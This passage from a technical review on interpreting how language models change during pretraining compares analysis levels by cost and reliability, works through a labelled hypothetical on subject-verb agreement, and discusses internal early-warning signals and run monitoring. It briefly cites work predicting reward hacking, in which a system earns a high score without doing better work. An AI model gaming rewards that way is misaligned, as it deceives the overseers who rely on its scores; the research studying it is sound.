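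The final score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. The IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored 1.00 when the researchers replaced the activations outside it with activations from corrupted sentences, but 0.24 when they set those activations to zero. Researchers should therefore use both tests at every checkpoint, or at least use the same test for the whole curve.

Finer units add more work for people than for computers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a search over neurons took 147 seconds, almost the same as a search over heads and MLP blocks. The researchers set both searches to keep 70 per cent of the units. The search over heads and blocks therefore kept 371 components, while the finer search kept about 826,000 neurons and attention-head channels, too many for anyone to inspect by hand.

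### Comparing the levels

The percentages below refer to the billion-parameter example. The last column gives the largest models that researchers have followed through pretraining with each kind of measurement.

| Level | What researchers must know first | Computing cost | Human effort | What the signal can establish | Typical false result | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A test, or just some text | 0.01% | Low | When predictions change | A jump that the metric creates | 12 billion parameters (Tigges and colleagues) |
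| Residual stream | Labels for a probe; nothing for effective rank | About 0.01% | Low to moderate | When information becomes readable | Readable information that the model doesn't use | 12 billion (Li and colleagues) |
| Heads and MLP blocks | An attention pattern, or pairs of sentences | Under 0.01% | Moderate | Which components the output depends on, if exact patching agrees | A new circuit that comes from a new sample of sentences | 13 billion for head scores (Olsson and colleagues); 7 billion for circuits (Hakimi and colleagues) |
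| Features | Which layer to study, and a dictionary size | 1 to 16% | High | Which properties a layer represents, and when | An old feature that looks new | 6.9 billion for a middle layer (Ge and colleagues); 7 billion for the readout (He and colleagues) |
| Neurons | Inputs that should activate them | Little for a few; 29% for all of them separately | High | A nearly complete mechanism in a small network | A selective neuron that the network doesn't need | 7 billion (work that Wilam cites) |
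| LLC | Sampler settings | 1.7 to 70% | Moderate for tuning, high for interpretation | That the solution became more or less complex | A stage that the sampler's settings create | 1 billion (Ji and colleagues) |

For most questions, it is best to use the level that takes the least work and can still distinguish between the remaining explanations. A behavioural test can show that a model starts to answer correctly at 8 billion tokens, but not whether the information was missing before then or present but unused. Finding that out takes a probe and then an ablation. Analysing features is worth the work when a component keeps its role but its contribution to the behaviour changes.

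The LLC is most useful for a small model when nobody knows what to look for. For a model with a billion parameters, losses on individual tokens and a set of head scores are a better starting point because they take less compute and are easier to interpret. They will miss mechanisms that don't fit any of the scores, but the LLC estimates for Pythia-1B haven't yet tracked circuit components well enough to make up for that.

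### From a cheap scan to a causal test

The costs suggest working in this order:

1. Test behaviour at every checkpoint, using a continuous measure.
2. Obtain closely spaced checkpoints around any large change.
3. Find the components whose effects changed, and confirm them with exact patching.
4. Study features or neurons only in those components and the layers they read from.
5. Repeat the main measurements with other seeds, and interfere with training to test the proposed cause.

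Bau Lab gives its students similar advice: start with small models, space checkpoints logarithmically and save expensive analyses for key transitions. This approach can miss changes in mechanism that don't affect behaviour, as when one successor head replaced another in Pythia-160M. Adding head scores to the first scan helps catch them. Xu's test of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens would take only $10^{17}$ operations for 100 checkpoints of the example model. Early checkpoints need full numerical precision, though. Xu found that at half precision, some attention values in Pythia became too small to represent, which made the scores undefined.

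Researchers don't know where they will need closely spaced checkpoints until they have scanned the run. One solution is to save two kinds of checkpoint. A copy of the example model's weights takes about 2 gigabytes, while a copy from which training can resume takes about 12, because it includes the optimiser's stored averages and more precise weights. Developers could save many weights-only copies and a few resumable ones. To study a change closely, researchers could then rerun training from the last resumable copy before it, saving weights more often.

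### A hypothetical jump in subject-verb agreement

Suppose the example model has a checkpoint every 3 billion tokens, and its choice of verb improves sharply between 6 and 9 billion. All the results in this example are invented.

The researchers first compare two kinds of sentence. For "The teachers are", the log-probability of "are" already exceeds that of "is" by 3 nats at 6 billion training tokens. For "The teachers near the desk are", the difference rises from −0.4 nats at 6 billion tokens to 1.6 at 9 billion. The model therefore already treated "teachers" as plural before the jump, and then learned to ignore the nearer noun, "desk". The log-probability difference is continuous, so a threshold in the metric can't explain the rise.

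They resume training from 6 billion tokens with the same data order and save 30 closely spaced checkpoints, which show that most of the rise occurs between 7.1 and 7.5 billion. Next, they run edge attribution at one checkpoint before the rise and one after, combine the top edges into one list, and measure each edge's effect exactly by patching it at both checkpoints. One head on the list begins to attend from "desk" to "teachers" at 6.8 billion tokens, but ablating it makes little difference until 7.2 billion.

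The delay suggests that another part was missing. The researchers train a crosscoder on the layer that the head reads from, using only six checkpoints. A feature for the ends of phrases such as "near the desk" appears at 7.1 billion tokens, which would fit the order that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-160M. In the later checkpoints, removing this feature makes the head attend to "desk" again.

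The researchers still don't know whether the model needed this head to learn the skill. They continue training six copies of the checkpoint at 6 billion tokens, switching off the head in three and a random head in the same layer in the other three, which serve as controls. If the jump comes on time only in the controls, the head helped to produce it. If the jump comes late in the copies without the head because another head has taken over, the model needed the mechanism but not that particular head.

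The random controls matter because a circuit's components don't always have more effect than randomly chosen ones. Seth and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only the weights that a circuit ranked highest. Across 16 combinations of model and ranking method, this improved accuracy no more on average than fine-tuning a random set of weights of the same size.

Finally, the researchers train four new seeds to 9 billion tokens and check whether the feature, the dependence on a head and the improvement in behaviour appear in the same order in each run. They don't expect the head to have the same number each time.

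| Step | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural scan of 100 checkpoints | $2\times10^{17}$ | 0.01% |
| Repeating 3 billion tokens of training | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 1% |
| Attribution and exact patching at 30 checkpoints | Under $10^{17}$ | Under 0.01% |
| Crosscoder for six checkpoints, on 400 million tokens | $7\times10^{18}$ | 0.4% |
| Six altered copies, 3 billion tokens each | $1.1\times10^{20}$ | 6% |
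| Four new seeds, 9 billion tokens each | $2.2\times10^{20}$ | 12% |

The whole investigation takes about 19 per cent as much computing as pretraining, and the altered copies and new seeds account for more than nine-tenths of that. Feature analysis no longer takes the most computing once researchers have narrowed down where to look. A team with less money could run the causal test on a smaller model, or use Pythia's public seeds to compare runs.

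### Signals that come before behaviour

If an internal change reliably came before a change in behaviour, it could serve as an early warning. One candidate is restricted loss, which begins to fall long before a grokking network's test accuracy jumps. Another is syntactic attention, which appeared in BERT shortly before grammar improved. Barez and colleagues also describe work by Zucchet and colleagues in which the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a performance plateau, before rapid improvement.

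Xu looked for a more general signal in the effective rank of each head's output. For all ten final induction heads in three models, the rank rose one or two checkpoints before the head passed the threshold for induction. The rank rose two to four checkpoints early for attention sinks, but it did not rise early for previous-token heads.

For Pythia's strongest induction head, Xu puts the signal's rise at 0.5 billion tokens and the crossing at 6.3 billion, about twelve times later. The real gap is probably smaller, because the model already had an induction head by 2.1 billion tokens. Xu's comparison also covers only the signal's lead over an attention pattern, so it doesn't show how long the signal appears before the model's answers improve.

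### Why hindsight flatters a signal

Researchers usually identify a mechanism in a finished model, design a measure for it and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. This procedure finds cases in which an early signal preceded the mechanism, but misses those in which the signal appeared and no mechanism formed. Suppose effective rank rises early in 40 of a model's 128 heads, and three of those 40 become the model's only induction heads. The rise preceded every induction head, but 37 of the 40 rises were false warnings. False warnings are likely in real models too, because many other kinds of head also have high effective rank.

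Some measures, such as restricted loss, can't give a warning without information from the end of training. Bau Lab's course material claims that researchers could have predicted grokking 2,000 epochs early by tracking circuit strength, but Nanda and colleagues don't claim this. The LLC doesn't require a known mechanism, but Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

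Forecasting has worked better with methods that don't use circuits. Barez and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on a task and use the results to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. They also cite a model that predicts reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing better work, from measurements such as the diversity of the system's outputs. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, the model rates the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time.

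### What a test made in advance would require

To test an internal warning properly, researchers would need to commit to the details before the event:

1. Choose a signal and a threshold that use only information available at that point in training.
2. State which behaviour should change, how they will measure it and by when.
3. Apply the rule to runs that played no part in choosing it.
4. Report every false alarm and every change that came without a warning.
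5. Compare the result with a forecast that ignores the model's internals.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Abilities tend to appear at similar steps across Pythia's seeds, so predicting the same step as in an earlier run would work well. An internal signal would have to beat that prediction on runs where the timing differs, for example because researchers changed the data or the learning rate.

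The test also needs many runs. If researchers chose a signal using five of the Pythia-410M runs, and it then gave a correct warning in each of the other five, the true rate of missed warnings could still be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent would take 29 runs without a miss.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. In earlier work on predicting which texts a model will memorise, Biderman and colleagues argued for catching as many cases as possible, because a false alarm wastes only the little compute used in a trial run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the text. False alarms matter more if each one stops a large training run. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what range is acceptable for a signal and what to do if it leaves that range. They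 know of no published system that monitors a run, intervenes and checks the result at scale.

Nghiem and colleagues tested their fine-tuning monitor on new datasets, so it meets the third condition, but it rarely gave a warning before the behaviour changed.
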